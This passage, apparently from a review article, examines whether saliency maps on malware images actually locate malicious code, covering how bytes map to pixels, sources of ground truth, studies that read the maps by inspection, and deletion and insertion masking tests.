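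The width of the picture also determines which bytes a cell covers, although each cell covers one forty-ninth of the file at any width. Nataraj's table switches from 768 to 1,024 pixels at 1,000 kB, just below the size of the example file. Byte number 420,000 falls in the second column of cells at a width of 1,024, but in the seventh, on the opposite side of the map, at a width of 768.

Bhavikatti and Stamp point out that the row breaks also separate bytes that are adjacent in the program. Rietveldt tried to reduce this effect by mirroring randomly chosen images from left to right during training, but later considered this a poor choice because it reverses the order of the bytes. Bhavikatti and Stamp also mirrored images, and rotated and zoomed them slightly. Reversing the bytes in a row destroys the machine code there, so a network that still classifies mirrored images correctly must be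 relying on something other than intact instructions, at least for those images.

### Pictures without places

Some malware images don't record where bytes occur in the file. In one of the eight formats that Bhavikatti and Stamp compared, the image is a 256-by-256 table that counts pairs of adjacent bytes. The letters "PE" in the signature, bytes 80 and 69, add one to the count in row 80, column 69, and so does every other place in the file where 80 comes immediately before 69.

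A bright pixel in such a picture identifies a pair of byte values, not a location in the file. A cell of a 7 by 7 grid covers about 1,340 of the 65,536 possible pairs. An analyst could search the file for those pairs, but would probably find them scattered through code, text and data. A circular version of this table scored best on Bhavikatti and Stamp's measure of faithfulness, so the maps that best matched the network's behaviour in their experiment were of no use for locating code.

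### What could serve as ground truth

Once someone has converted a highlight into ranges of bytes, several sources could help to identify the contents.

| Source | What it marks | Smallest unit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section table | The start and end of each file section | A section | Names can mislead |
| Disassembly | Instructions, functions and the calls between them | An instruction | Tools disagree about where functions begin |
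| capa, a rule-based tool | Capabilities, such as connecting to a web server | Usually a function | Misses disguised behaviour |
| Annotation by hand | Functions that serve the attack | Usually a function | Slow, and open to revision |
| Analysts' reports | Techniques that the malware uses | Usually the whole program | Seldom give a location |

The section table is the easiest to use because it lists exact positions in the file. It is also the crudest, because a code section contains the code for everything the program can do, including opening windows and formatting dates. Section names differ so much between files, especially Linux ones, that Rietveldt had to sort them into five broad groups before averaging.

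The table can also stay the same when the contents change. Several of the packers in Rietveldt's experiment compressed or encrypted only the code section, so that section held scrambled data in those files. The harmful code had also been removed from the samples for safety before the experiment, so a highlight on the code section could not have marked working malicious code in any of them.

Disassembly is much finer, but its output is partly guesswork. Pang, Yu and colleagues studied nine popular open-source tools and describe disassembly as hard, with tools using a variety of strategies. *Padding Matters* (2025) tested tools on Windows files containing 1,092,820 functions in all, and showed that changing only the padding between functions affects whether the tools find where a function begins. If a tool gets this wrong, a label can end up on the neighbouring function.

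Most of the functions a disassembler finds in a malware program have nothing to do with the attack. Xuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent*, compiled 18 leaked malware projects and counted the functions before and after compilation. A keylogger, which records what the victim types, had 25 functions in its source code and 1,361 in the finished program. The compiler and its libraries supplied most of the rest. A highlighted region of this program's code could easily contain nothing that its author wrote.

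### Rules for capabilities

The tool capa, from the security company FireEye, searches disassembled code with rules that experts wrote by hand. Each rule describes a capability, such as "create process" or "write file". Since harmless programs also create processes and write files, a match shows what the code can do without showing that it is malicious.

*DeepReflect* (Downing, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) tested capa on malware with available source code. Capa found 43 percent of the malicious components, compared with 80 percent for the paper's own tool. It missed the function that logged keystrokes, among others. Programs normally call Windows functions by name, and capa's rules rely heavily on those names, but this function looked up the names only while running.

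The two percentages make the comparison look clearer than it is. Downing and colleagues chose the 80 percent figure, setting their tool's threshold separately for each sample to reach it, and measured the number of false alarms. *基于二进制重构的恶意函数异常检测方法* (田, 彭 and colleagues, 2024), a Chinese paper about a similar detector, reports that on other files its detector found 80.1 percent of malicious functions, 10.7 percentage points more than capa, which puts capa at about 69 percent. How much capa misses evidently depends on the malware, and a region it leaves unlabelled may still be malicious.

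### Labels made by hand

The most direct approach is to have people mark the malicious functions. Downing and colleagues did this for three programs: rbot, which lets an attacker control a network of infected computers, and pegasus and carbanak, which target banks. They identified the malicious functions in the source code, then searched the compiled programs for matching text strings and calls to Windows. Depending on the program, they could not find between 14 and 30 percent of the malicious functions this way, and these kept the label "benign".

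Some labels were also wrong. The tool flagged a function that the researchers had marked as harmless, and when they looked again, they found that it erased the victim's history of remote connections. They corrected this label and others like it. The corrections were reasonable, but checking labels mainly where a tool disagrees with them tends to improve that tool's score. *Explainable Android Malware Detection and Malicious Code Localization Using Graph Attention* (2025) also had to revise an existing set of labels, after closer inspection showed malicious behaviour in parts of the apps those labels had missed.

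DeepReflect includes a rare test of a saliency method against labels of this kind. Downing and colleagues trained a network to recognise malware families and benign files from a table of code features, and used SHAP to score each part of the code. They compared these scores with those of their own tool, which learns to reconstruct harmless code and flags whatever it reconstructs badly. SHAP was worse at locating the malicious functions. It may still have described the classifier correctly, because a classifier can identify a family by a library that all its members share, and a faithful map would then mark that library.

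Xuan and colleagues found no public dataset that labels the functions in compiled programs by attack technique, so they built one from their 18 projects. Because they compiled the programs themselves, they could match each function in the source to its compiled version. The dataset covers only 122 functions, each labelled with entries from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

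Their examples show why it is hard to label a range of bytes "malicious". One function collects the cookies from a browser and saves them to a file. This counts as preparing stolen data only if another function later sends the file to the attacker. The same bytes could be part of a theft or of a backup program, whereas a dog's ear is part of a dog wherever the rest of the animal is.

Hand labelling also takes a long time. For *BinXSight* (2026), three experts with at least seven years' experience each checked descriptions of 110 programs, 19 of them malicious. This took 336 hours, about three per program, although a language model had written the first drafts. At that rate, the 10,868 labelled files in BIG 2015 would take about 33,000 hours, and describing whole programs is less detailed work than marking bytes.

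Xuan and colleagues found that analysts' published reports usually list techniques for the malware as a whole, not for individual functions. Reports that do discuss a function often print only a fragment of it and don't include the program. Of the eight real samples they collected, only two came with a detailed report of techniques, and some of the behaviour in those reports belonged to other files used in the same attack. Descriptions of the malware family can't replace reports on the sample, because two members of a family can use different techniques. For samples that had reports, the researchers' language-model system found an average of 10.5 techniques per sample that the reports did not mention. A technique's absence from a report is therefore weak evidence that the code lacks it.

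### Packed files and small targets

Packing undermines nearly all of these sources. Disassembling a packed file reveals the routine that restores the program, but not the compressed program itself. The usual remedy is to unpack the file first, as Downing and colleagues did. Their unpacking tool worked on 47,878 of 64,245 malware files, so about a quarter dropped out.

Even when unpacking succeeds, the labels refer to positions in the unpacked file, while the saliency map refers to the packed one. Compression does not keep a function's bytes in a recognisable block of the same size, so there is generally no simple way to transfer a label from one file to the other. At best, an analyst can say that the malicious function is somewhere in a highlighted block of static.

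Even with perfect labels on an unpacked file, the map's grid can be too coarse to isolate the malicious code. Suppose the malicious functions in the one-megabyte example form a single block of 10,000 bytes. The block takes up about ten rows of pixels and crosses all seven cells of a grid row. If it lies entirely within that row, it makes up less than 7 percent of each cell. The best possible map on this grid would therefore still highlight at least 93 percent other bytes.

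A fair comparison should therefore start from the share of brightness that malicious functions would receive by chance. If they make up 5 percent of a file and receive 5 percent of the map's total brightness, the map has not located them, even if a bright patch lies over one of them.

### How analysts judge malware

Some researchers ask experts whether a highlighted region looks sensible. This test is useful only if experts and networks rely on similar evidence, and Aonzo, Han and colleagues (2023) found in *Humans vs. Machines in Malware Classification* that the two may not.

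In one study, 110 people (38 experts and 72 novices) played an online game in which each had an hour to decide which of 20 Windows programs were malicious. Players started with a blank report on each program and spent points to reveal parts of it, such as its network traffic, the files it opened, or its icons and other resources. Their choices showed which evidence they thought was worth having.

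Experts got 16.1 of the 20 right on average, and novices got 13.7. Both groups preferred much the same evidence. Apart from antivirus verdicts, the experts looked most often at network traffic, the processes the program started and its use of files, all of which come from running the program. They looked least often at the resources.

Aonzo and colleagues also trained two machine-learning models on 21,944 reports. With every feature available except the antivirus results, both performed about as well as an average expert. But they relied more on features of the file itself, and the most useful of these was the resources, which the experts chose last. When given only the evidence that experts had chosen to see, the models did worse than random guessing.

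In these experiments, a highlight on a program's resources, such as its icon, could have accurately shown what the model used, even though an analyst might reasonably dismiss it as a mistake. A map may also please an expert only by chance. Experts were also poor judges of their own reliability, with 49 percent making more errors than the number of programs they had said they were unsure about.

The models in this study worked from written reports, so the result may not carry over exactly to image networks. The gap could well be wider for images, because experts preferred evidence of what a program does when it runs, and a malware image contains no record of that.

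### What analysts want from explanations

Also in 2023, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 people who work in security, from front-line analysts to managers, for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. They described four kinds of explanation, one of which highlighted the features that mattered most to a verdict. Fifteen participants thought this kind would help, although only three had seen it in a security tool.

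Ten participants wanted explanations to check whether a model was right, and nine to understand the attack. Several said they would compare the model's reasoning with their own. Others worried about the extra work, or feared that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false alarm.

Their approval is weak support for saliency maps on malware images. Mink and colleagues' example of a highlighted feature was a file's contact with a server known to belong to attackers. An analyst can look up the server and block it, but a bright patch over 21,400 bytes gives the analyst nothing comparable to act on. Interviews also record what people expect to find useful, which may differ from what improves their decisions.

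More recent work has moved towards explanations in words. *REx86* (2025) had 63 malware-analysis students examine a specially written program with help from a language model and rate whether the answers improved their understanding of individual lines of code. This task is closer to an analyst's daily work than the game or the interviews. But the study compared two language models with each other, and none of the three studies gave people a saliency map of a malware image and measured whether they found malicious code faster.

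### Explanations that start from code

Another way to avoid the arithmetic is to give the network code instead of pixels, so that it highlights code an analyst can read. Many detectors of this kind represent a program as a graph. Each node is a basic block, a run of instructions with no jump until the end, and the links show which block can follow which. In *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks*, Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues (2026) argue that highlighting whole blocks is still too coarse, since a block can contain many instructions and the explanation doesn't show which of them mattered.

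Their assembly flow graph has one node per instruction. Such graphs are very large, so they work in stages:

1. They merge neighbouring blocks to shrink the ordinary graph, train a network on the result, and use an explanation method to find the most important part.
2. They expand that part back into single instructions.
3. They train a second network on the expanded parts and explain its output, which yields a small set of instructions.

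They test whether an explanation is sufficient, meaning that the network gives the same classification from the selected part alone, and whether it is necessary, meaning that removing that part changes the classification. They report that some degrees of merging improved both the explanations and the detection.

The final explanation is much more precise than a highlighted malware image because it identifies single instructions instead of 146 scattered pieces. However, it describes the second network, which received only the parts that the first stage selected, so it doesn't directly explain how the first network classified the whole program. Identifying an instruction also doesn't establish that it is malicious, so these explanations need to be checked against ground truth as much as saliency maps do.

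Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, propose an automatic check for that last step. Their detector uses named features of a file, such as the Windows functions it calls. Two people independently build a table that links these features to known attack behaviours. For each file, the software takes the features with the highest attribution scores, looks up their behaviours, and compares this set, M, with the set R that capa has already assigned to the file:

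C = 2 × |M ∩ R| / (|M| + |R|)

If the top features suggest three behaviours, capa lists four, and two appear in both sets, the score is 2 × 2 / (3 + 4) ≈ 0.57. Alharbi and Syed plan to repeat the calculation with the table shuffled to find out how much agreement arises by chance. They treat capa's tags as a reference rather than the truth, and say that agreement shows an explanation is plausible, not that it is correct. A detector could rely on a header field and still score well if its next few features happened to match capa's tags.

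The check would be hard to adapt to malware images because a cell is not a named feature that can be looked up in a table. An analyst could list every function that overlaps a bright cell and collect capa's tags for them. But in the one-megabyte example, the cell cuts across a stretch of almost 150,000 bytes, which probably includes hundreds of functions if it is code. A cell anywhere in the file could therefore pick up many of the file's tags, so its score would be meaningful only when compared with the scores of randomly chosen cells.

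## Studies that interpret the maps by inspection

The quickest way to interpret a saliency map is to look at it, note which part of the malware image is bright, and think of a reason the network might use it. *Towards an interpretable deep learning model for mobile malware detection* (Iadarola, Martinelli and Mercaldo, 2021) did much to start this practice, which grew out of a workshop paper by Iadarola, Martinelli and colleagues (2020) on judging whether a prediction is reliable. The 2021 study tested a convolutional network on 8,446 Android apps from six malware families and one class of trusted apps, and reported an average accuracy of 0.96 to 0.97. It proposed that analysts use such explanations to compare models.

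### From shared code to malicious behaviour

Iadarola, Martinelli and Mercaldo explain the reasoning in the research magazine *ERCIM News*. Members of a family share code, so their images look alike in places, and a Grad-CAM map should therefore reveal the area "symptomatic of a malicious behaviour exhibited by a family". The premise is reasonable, but the area that the map highlights need not be malicious. Apps in one family may also share an advertising library, a set of icons or a build tool, and any of these would help a network to recognise the family.

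In the first of the article's two examples, an app from the FakeInstaller family, the map marks a grey area in the lower middle of the image. The second, an app from the Airpush family, has a similar grey area, but its map marks the top of the image instead. This suggests that the network responds to differences that a viewer would miss, but the maps don't show what those differences are, and there is only one app from each family. Iadarola and colleagues left studying the highlighted source code to future work, so they had not checked whether either area contained anything malicious.

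Later papers were often just as confident. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence-Based IoT Device Malware Detection Mechanism Using Image Visualization*, an analyst may inspect the pixels "to discover the exact malware attack and its patterns". Mercaldo and Santone (2023), in *An Explainable Convolutional Neural Network for Dynamic Android Malware Detection*, had a better basis for such a claim, because they made their images from a record of what each app did when it ran. But their network's precision was 0.715. If that figure is for the malicious class, 285 of every 1,000 apps that the network flagged were harmless. The software can also draw a map for each of those harmless apps, and the bright area would look just as much like a sign of malware.

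*Deep Learning Fusion For Effective Malware Detection* (Johny, Vinod P. and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the prominent regions of averaged Grad-CAM maps as family signatures. The paper uses three kinds of image, none of which is an ordinary picture of the file. The first is a table of byte pairs, which doesn't show where in the file the pairs occur. The second is a line graph of entropy, a measure of how evenly the byte values are spread. The third displays the bits that a hash function produces from the names of the program's instructions. Hash functions are designed to scramble their input, so a bright patch in the third image has no readable meaning. The maps may still differ reliably between families, but an analyst could not turn them into a signature without first translating each patch back into bytes or instructions.

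### Claims about meaningful parts of the file

In *Advancing malware imagery classification with explainable deep learning*, Nazim, Alam and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that Grad-CAM maps help to confirm that their model's focus "aligns with familiar malware behaviors and formations". They combined two image collections, Malimg and MaleVis, and trained a neural network that classified 96.06 percent of the images correctly. They then applied SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, and they make the claim after showing Grad-CAM maps of four images.

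The article includes a table of 22 features that interest malware analysts, such as header patterns, the import table, calls to Windows functions and file size. It does not link any of these features to a bright region in any of the four images. Some could not be linked because they do not correspond to particular pixels, such as file size and a missing digital signature, which the table lists as a reason for distrust.

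The claim would also hold for almost any map, because headers, code, data, resources and overlay together make up nearly all of a program file, and almost any bright region will fall on one of them. To show alignment, Nazim and colleagues would have had to convert the bright regions into byte ranges, look up what those bytes contain, and check whether randomly placed regions of the same size aligned less well.

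Bhavikatti and Stamp have since made the claim more firmly, writing that the examples demonstrate that highlighted regions often align with meaningful parts of the program, such as headers, code and resources, and that this increases trust in the model. *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification* (Ebrahimi, Jureček and Stamp, 2026), which has the same date and was also co-written by Mark Stamp, warns that highly activated regions may instead reflect byte layout, section structure, padding or side effects of the image conversion. Four maps, with no tracing of the highlighted regions back to the file, are not enough to tell which reading is correct.

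### Six networks and their family averages

In *Through the Static*, Brosolo and colleagues averaged the maps within each malware family, separately for each of their six networks, instead of showing isolated examples. Averaging reduces the influence of a single unusual file, but it can produce a pattern that appears in no individual map. If half the maps in a family are bright only at the top and half only at the bottom, the average is moderately bright at both ends.

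The saliency maps for ResNet50, DenseNet121 and EfficientNetB0 highlighted the same parts of the image for two Malimg families, Rbot!gen and Agent.FYI. For AntiFW, a VX-Zoo family, the maps for DenseNet121 and ResNet50 mainly highlighted the top of the image, while those for EfficientNetB0 highlighted other areas.

This difference does not come from a gap in performance, since DenseNet121 scored 0.966 on VX-Zoo and EfficientNetB0 scored 0.969. Yet the similarity of their HiResCAM maps was only 1.792, compared with 2.925 for DenseNet121 and ResNet50. As noted earlier, these figures can't be the averages described in the paper, but they should still rank the pairs correctly if each figure covers the same families.

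A map therefore describes a network as well as a file, which fits the argument by Caraker and colleagues that equally accurate models can rely on different features. Two networks with different maps may both be right, and may even use the same property. For example, both could respond to static, one near the top of the file and the other near the bottom. Agreement between maps does not prove that the networks have learned a sound way to classify files, because all six learned from the same files and labels. If every member of a family has the same icon, all six may learn the icon.

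The choice of saliency method also affects which networks seem alike. With Grad-CAM, the most similar pair on VX-Zoo is VGG16 and IMCFN, a modified VGG16. With HiResCAM, VGG16 is closer to a custom network designed by Gibert and colleagues.

Bhavikatti and Stamp tested for family patterns with a classifier instead of by eye. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on features extracted from Grad-CAM images. It identified the correct family for 77.7 percent of the test files, compared with an earlier best of about 75 percent on the same dataset. The maps therefore seem to contain a good deal of information about families, but some of it may come from the correct labels, because Bhavikatti and Stamp computed each map for the file's true family. If they did this for the test files too, it may have raised the classifier's accuracy.

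### Following highlights into the file

Brosolo and colleagues also opened the program files to see what the bright regions contained, which most studies of this kind do not do. They describe this step for three VX-Zoo families.

The averaged map for Elkern had one bright area at the top, over the header, and another near the end, over the resources section. That section contained the strings DVCLAL and PACKAGEINFO, which identify a program built with Delphi, a programming tool. Brosolo and colleagues suggest making a signature from these strings, header values, exported functions and the entry point, where the program starts running.

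The Delphi strings are traces of the build process, since harmless Delphi programs contain them too. They may not even come from the malware's author, because Elkern is a parasitic virus that attaches itself to other programs, and the strings could belong to one of those. A signature that includes them might still identify Elkern well, but only a search through other malware families and benign files would show how often it raises false alarms.

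For Vtflooder, malware that floods online scanning services with files, the highlight fell between two sections, just before the list of imported functions. Brosolo and colleagues call this unusual and recommend further study. The map's coarse resolution may explain it, because one cell can easily cover parts of both sections, and smoothing can then put the brightest point on the boundary.

The Expiro example is the most detailed. The map highlighted the end of a section created by UPX, a common packer, where entropy was higher than in the rest of the section. Brosolo and colleagues interpreted this part as packed resources. Just before it, where the map was brightest, they found a repeating pattern of the byte FF (255 in decimal), which appears as white pixels. They call this pattern a meaningful and specific signature for the family.

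Repeated FF bytes are a common filler, and the paper doesn't report how often the pattern occurs in other families or in harmless files. The example also may not come from Expiro, because the caption of the picture showing these bytes labels the sample Elkern. Even if the pattern is unique to Expiro, it is a texture with no known connection to Expiro's behavior, which includes stealing information.

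Tracing the bright patch to specific bytes was useful because other researchers can look for those bytes. The tracing led to a set of Delphi strings, a boundary between sections and a run of filler, none of which is known to be malicious code.

### Do dissimilar maps make a network more robust?

Brosolo and colleagues used the same similarity measure to compare each network's family maps with one another. A score of 1 would mean that the network had identical maps for every family. They argue that a network with a low score uses different regions to tell families apart and is therefore more robust.

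| Network | BIG 2015: accuracy | BIG 2015: map similarity | Malimg: accuracy | Malimg: map similarity | VX-Zoo: accuracy | VX-Zoo: map similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 0.983 | 0.601 | 0.990 | 0.483 | 0.969 | 0.526 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.985 | 0.610 | 0.984 | 0.587 | 0.966 | 0.597 |
| ResNet50 | 0.979 | 0.541 | 0.986 | 0.492 | 0.945 | 0.572 |

On BIG 2015 they consider ResNet50 more robust than DenseNet121, although DenseNet121 is more accurate. On VX-Zoo they recommend EfficientNetB0 because of its lower similarity score.

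A network is normally called robust if it keeps working when its input changes, for instance when someone packs the files. These scores come from unchanged files, so they don't measure that. The word has a different meaning in some of this literature. *Security Through the Eyes of AI* (Brosolo, Conti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 103 papers, lists robustness as a measure of how much the explanations for different families differ. The claim about ResNet50 is true by that definition, but it doesn't show how the network will handle new malware.

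The two meanings can differ widely, as two hypothetical networks show. The first recognises each family by its icon, and the icons lie at different heights in the files. Its maps are very dissimilar, but it fails as soon as the malware writers change the icons. The second looks at the code section in every file and distinguishes the families by the code's contents. Its maps are nearly identical, but it may well still work after the icons change.

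Brosolo and colleagues give one example that supports a link between similar maps and poor classification. Two variants of the Swizzor family in Malimg have very similar maps, and networks often confuse them, but the files are so alike that both results are to be expected. The table adds little support, since DenseNet121 has both the most similar maps and the highest accuracy on BIG 2015. A direct test would be to pack or rebuild the same files and check whether the networks with dissimilar maps lose less accuracy.

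### Three methods on 15 families

*The Road Less Traveled* comes closer to such a test. Brosolo and colleagues trained their own network on VX-Zoo and examined it with HiResCAM, SHAP and occlusion maps. They also averaged the malware images of each family. Areas that are the same in every file stay sharp in the averaged image, while those that vary blur.

They sorted the families into four groups by how their maps looked. They reported the group for 14 of the 15 families, but not for Alman.

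| Pattern | Families | What the maps show |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Elkern, Expiro, Parite, Virut, Sality, Inject | Broad areas at the top and bottom |
| Specific | AntiFW, Debris, WBNA, Wabot | Narrower areas, mostly in or near the header or at the end |
| Distinctive overall | Nimnul, VB, Vtflooder | Many marks that together differ from those of other families |
| None | Lamer | No consistent area |

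The generic group allows a more favourable interpretation than the one Brosolo and colleagues give. At least three of its members, Elkern, Parite and Virut, infect other programs. Such viruses often add their code to the end of a file and change the header so that the added code runs first. Bright areas at the top and bottom could therefore mark the infection. They could also mark the host programs' headers and resources, or come from averaging. Comparing clean programs with infected copies would help distinguish these explanations, but the study has no such pairs.

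In the AntiFW files, all three methods highlighted the header, and the averaged picture was sharp only there. HiResCAM marked the leftmost part of the header, while SHAP and the occlusion maps marked a small spot just after that part. Brosolo and colleagues describe AntiFW as a catch-all label for Trojans that don't fit elsewhere, so it is not a true family. If thousands of files under such a label have nearly the same header, the same tool most likely built or packed them.

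For Debris, the network relied on the area just after the header, where these files have an unusual empty space. The space helps to identify the family, and it is perhaps the clearest case in the study of a highlight on something other than malicious code.

The averaged pictures of Nimnul, VB and Vtflooder were sharp nearly everywhere, so the files in each family are almost copies of one another. Most files in each family also come from a single year. All 465 Vtflooder files date from 2015, and 2,984 of the 3,043 Nimnul files date from 2021. When files are this similar, the network could identify the family from nearly any part of them, and which parts it uses may depend largely on chance.

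### Lamer

None of the three methods gave a consistent pattern for Lamer, although the network classified it reasonably well. Brosolo and colleagues conclude that the network uses different information in different areas each time, and that it is solid but cannot be explained with these tools.

Other explanations fit equally well. Every Lamer file in VX-Zoo is packed, and the label groups programs by tactics, such as avoiding detection, so the files may have quite different layouts. The network could use a texture that all of them share but that appears at a different height in each picture. It might also recognise Lamer partly by elimination, because the softmax function gives a family a high probability when the scores of all the others are low. The maps would then show little positive evidence, and rescaling would brighten whatever there was.

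An experimenter could test the first possibility by aligning the maps by file section instead of by position in the image. Without such a test, "solid" describes the network's accuracy but not the basis for its classifications. Lamer also shows that a network can classify a family well without producing a map that makes sense to a viewer.

### When the files change

Brosolo and colleagues then altered the files in two ways. They packed them with UPX, and they ran them through pymetangine, a program that replaces some instructions with equivalent ones. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of files assigned to a family that really belong to it, with recall, the share of a family's files that the network finds:

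F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They also retrained the network after adding altered copies to the training set.

| Test files | F1 with original training | F1 after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.8% | 87.7% |
| Instructions replaced | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| Packed with UPX | 35.7% | 51.1% |

Replacing instructions with pymetangine barely affected the maps or the score. This suggests that the network does not depend on exact instructions, but the evidence is weak because pymetangine changes only scattered parts of the code.

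Packing had a much larger effect. The packed and unpacked sets are not quite comparable, because UPX could pack only about 25 percent of the samples, and four of the 15 families had no packed samples at all. Elkern was left out because its files were already packed with UPX. It would be better to compare the same files before and after packing, but the mix of files is unlikely to explain a fall of 52 points. The paper describes the improvement from retraining as about 30 percent in accuracy, while the F1 score rose by 15.4 points. Performance on packed files remained poor even after the network had trained on files from the same packer.

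The maps also changed, with HiResCAM and SHAP giving less weight to the top of the image and more to the bottom. Brosolo and colleagues explain that UPX rewrites the header and sections but copies the overlay, the data after the last section, unchanged. They think the network then relies more on the overlay because it is the only part that stays the same.

This explanation is plausible and much more specific than most interpretations of saliency maps, but packing also changes the proportions of the image. Suppose a file has 200 kB of headers and sections and 50 kB of overlay, and UPX shrinks the first part to 80 kB. The overlay's share of the image then rises from 20 percent to 38 percent. The bright area at the bottom could grow for this reason alone, even if the network responded to the same bytes as before.

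The low scores are another difficulty, because many of the packed files must have been misclassified, and the map of a misclassified file shows what led the network to the wrong answer. The overlay might be the part of a packed file that the network still recognises, or it might be causing the errors. Some files also have no overlay, so the bottom of the image is the last section. Removing the overlay from packed files and measuring the change in F1 would test the explanation directly.

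Even if the network does rely on the overlay, the highlight is not a sign of malice, since harmless programs have overlays too.

### Looking where analysts look

Brosolo and colleagues say the network's use of the top of the file is "not accidental". Human analysts and other classifiers give the header a lot of weight because it can contain information specific to a sample or family. They conclude with confidence that the network focuses on areas that are "objectively interesting from a classification point of view".

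For family classification, this is a fairly modest conclusion. *Through the Static* goes further and suggests that if a map highlights known malicious code, such as an encryption routine, an analyst can confirm that the model is making logical decisions. The argument that a network is sound because it looks where analysts look needs four premises:

1. The bright region really corresponds to the header, or to whatever part the analyst has in mind.
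2. The network used that region to reach its answer.
3. Analysts examine the region because it helps them to recognise malicious programs.
4. The network uses the same information in the region as the analysts do.

The coarse grid makes the first premise doubtful for large files, and testing the second requires an experiment. The third is partly true. Analysts do check headers for odd values, but in Aonzo and colleagues' game, experts looked most often at what a program did when it ran.

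The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, and inspection provides no evidence for it. An analyst may notice that a program starts running in an unexpected section, but the network may respond to the creation date, the compiler's version number or the section names that a packer leaves behind, all of which are in the same small part of the file. These build traces are fair evidence of a file's family but may be shortcuts in a detector.

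A bright header therefore does little to help a reader choose between the two explanations. In terms of probability,

odds after seeing the map = odds before × P(bright header if the network uses signs of malice) / P(bright header if it uses build traces)

If both kinds of network would highlight the header 80 percent of the time, the fraction is 0.8/0.8 = 1, and the odds do not change.

Brosolo and colleagues support their view by citing a 2023 study by Moreira and colleagues, who made images from the header alone and reached over 98 percent accuracy on a collection of ransomware. The result confirms that headers contain enough information for high accuracy, but it fits the rival explanation at least as well. The header does not contain the instructions that encrypt a victim's documents, so a network given only the header must be recognising ransomware by something else.

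Inspection also makes it too easy to find a favourable explanation. Brosolo and colleagues took a highlight on the header as a sign that the model was behaving sensibly, one on an empty space as a newly found family trait, and one between two sections as a starting point for research. When the maps for Lamer showed no pattern, they still called the model solid. An analyst could guard against this by writing down, before seeing any maps, which highlighted regions would count against the model.

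### Maps as a guide for analysts

A good defence of saliency maps, which avoids most of these objections, is that they can suggest where to start examining an unfamiliar file. A map used this way doesn't have to prove anything about malice, because the analyst will examine the bytes anyway. Brosolo and colleagues present their maps partly as a preliminary step, and say that the Expiro map let them skip a good deal of tedious analysis.

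A build trace can be useful for grouping related files. The Delphi strings in Elkern, for example, might help with this regardless of how they relate to the virus's behaviour.

Maps can also help explain errors. When ResNet50 misclassified a file from the WBNA family, Brosolo and colleagues compared the file's map with the family average and saw that the network had used very different areas. They found that the code section, normally characteristic of WBNA, had changed a great deal in this file. They already knew the correct label, so they needed the map only as a guide to where to look for the cause.

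Attackers can also use the maps. The survey by Brosolo, Conti and colleagues describes AMGmal, an attack that uses a variant of Grad-CAM to choose which bytes to alter. It changes only slack space, the unused gaps in a program file, so the malware still works. On Malimg, this guidance reduced the altered share of the file from 3.34 to 0.90 percent, and about 68 percent of the altered files evaded detection. This suggests that the maps contain usable information about the network, and it shows that bytes with no function in the program can change the network's classification.

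Whether saliency maps save analysts time depends on what the analysts would use otherwise. For AntiFW and Debris, the averaged malware images already showed the constant header and the empty space, and making those images requires no neural network. An entropy graph would have shown the dense block at the end of the Expiro section. A saliency map is worth the extra work only if it leads analysts to useful bytes faster than these simpler pictures do, but Brosolo and colleagues did not time the alternatives.

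## Masking tests: does the model need the highlighted region?

A masking test provides evidence about whether the network used the bright region of a saliency map, which inspecting the map cannot establish. The test overwrites chosen parts of a malware image, runs the network again and measures how the output changes. If the map marks what the network used, covering the bright parts should change the output more than covering equally large parts elsewhere.

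### Deletion and insertion curves

Two common masking tests, deletion and insertion, go through all the image's pixels from brightest to dimmest on the saliency map. The deletion test covers the pixels until the image is blank. The insertion test starts with a blank image and uncovers them. Both record the probability of the class at every step. With a good map, the probability falls quickly during deletion and rises quickly during insertion.

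Bhavikatti and Stamp reduce each curve to the average of its recorded values, which approximates the area under it, and subtract one from the other:

faithfulness = insertion average − deletion average

Suppose a network gives the correct family a probability of 0.9 for the complete image and 0.1 for a blank one, and each test has five steps.

| Share of pixels covered or uncovered | Deletion, map's order | Insertion, map's order | Deletion, random order | Insertion, random order |
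|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

The map's faithfulness is 0.74 − 0.20 = 0.54. The random order scores 0.16 instead of zero, because the insertion average includes the complete image while the deletion average includes the blank one. The other steps cancel out. With *n* steps and the same filler in both tests, a random order scores about

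(probability for the complete image − probability for the blank image) / *n*

A positive score is not enough to show that a map is better than chance. A low score can also be misleading, because duplicate evidence in a file makes the deletion curve fall more slowly even when the map is perfect.

### Images unlike the training data

The main flaw in these tests is that a partly covered malware image is unlike any image in the network's training data, so the output may change even if the covered region was unimportant.

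A network may misclassify an altered image that still contains enough evidence to identify its class, because it cannot use the evidence in that form. Mitu (2026), in *Why Does Aggressive Resizing Preserve Malware Image Classification Performance?*, trained networks on malware images of different sizes, using 10,010 unpacked files from 14 classes. Networks trained on 8 by 8 pixel images were more than 99 percent accurate, so even images that small contained enough evidence. Mitu also tested networks trained at 224 by 224 on images that had been shrunk and enlarged again. With resizing methods that average neighbouring pixels, accuracy was close to chance for images shrunk to 48 by 48, even though a 48 by 48 image has 36 times as many pixels as an 8 by 8 one.

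One precaution is to repeat a masking test with several fillers. If black, grey and random noise all cause a similar drop, the drop is less likely to come from a filler's resemblance to padding or packed data.

Random masks of the same size and shape are a more useful control because they make the image about as strange as masks over the highlighted regions do. Suppose covering the most highlighted tenth of each image lowers accuracy from 95 to 60 percent, while covering a random tenth lowers it to 85 percent. Random masking accounts for 10 points of the 35-point drop, so the other 25 are due to the mask's location.

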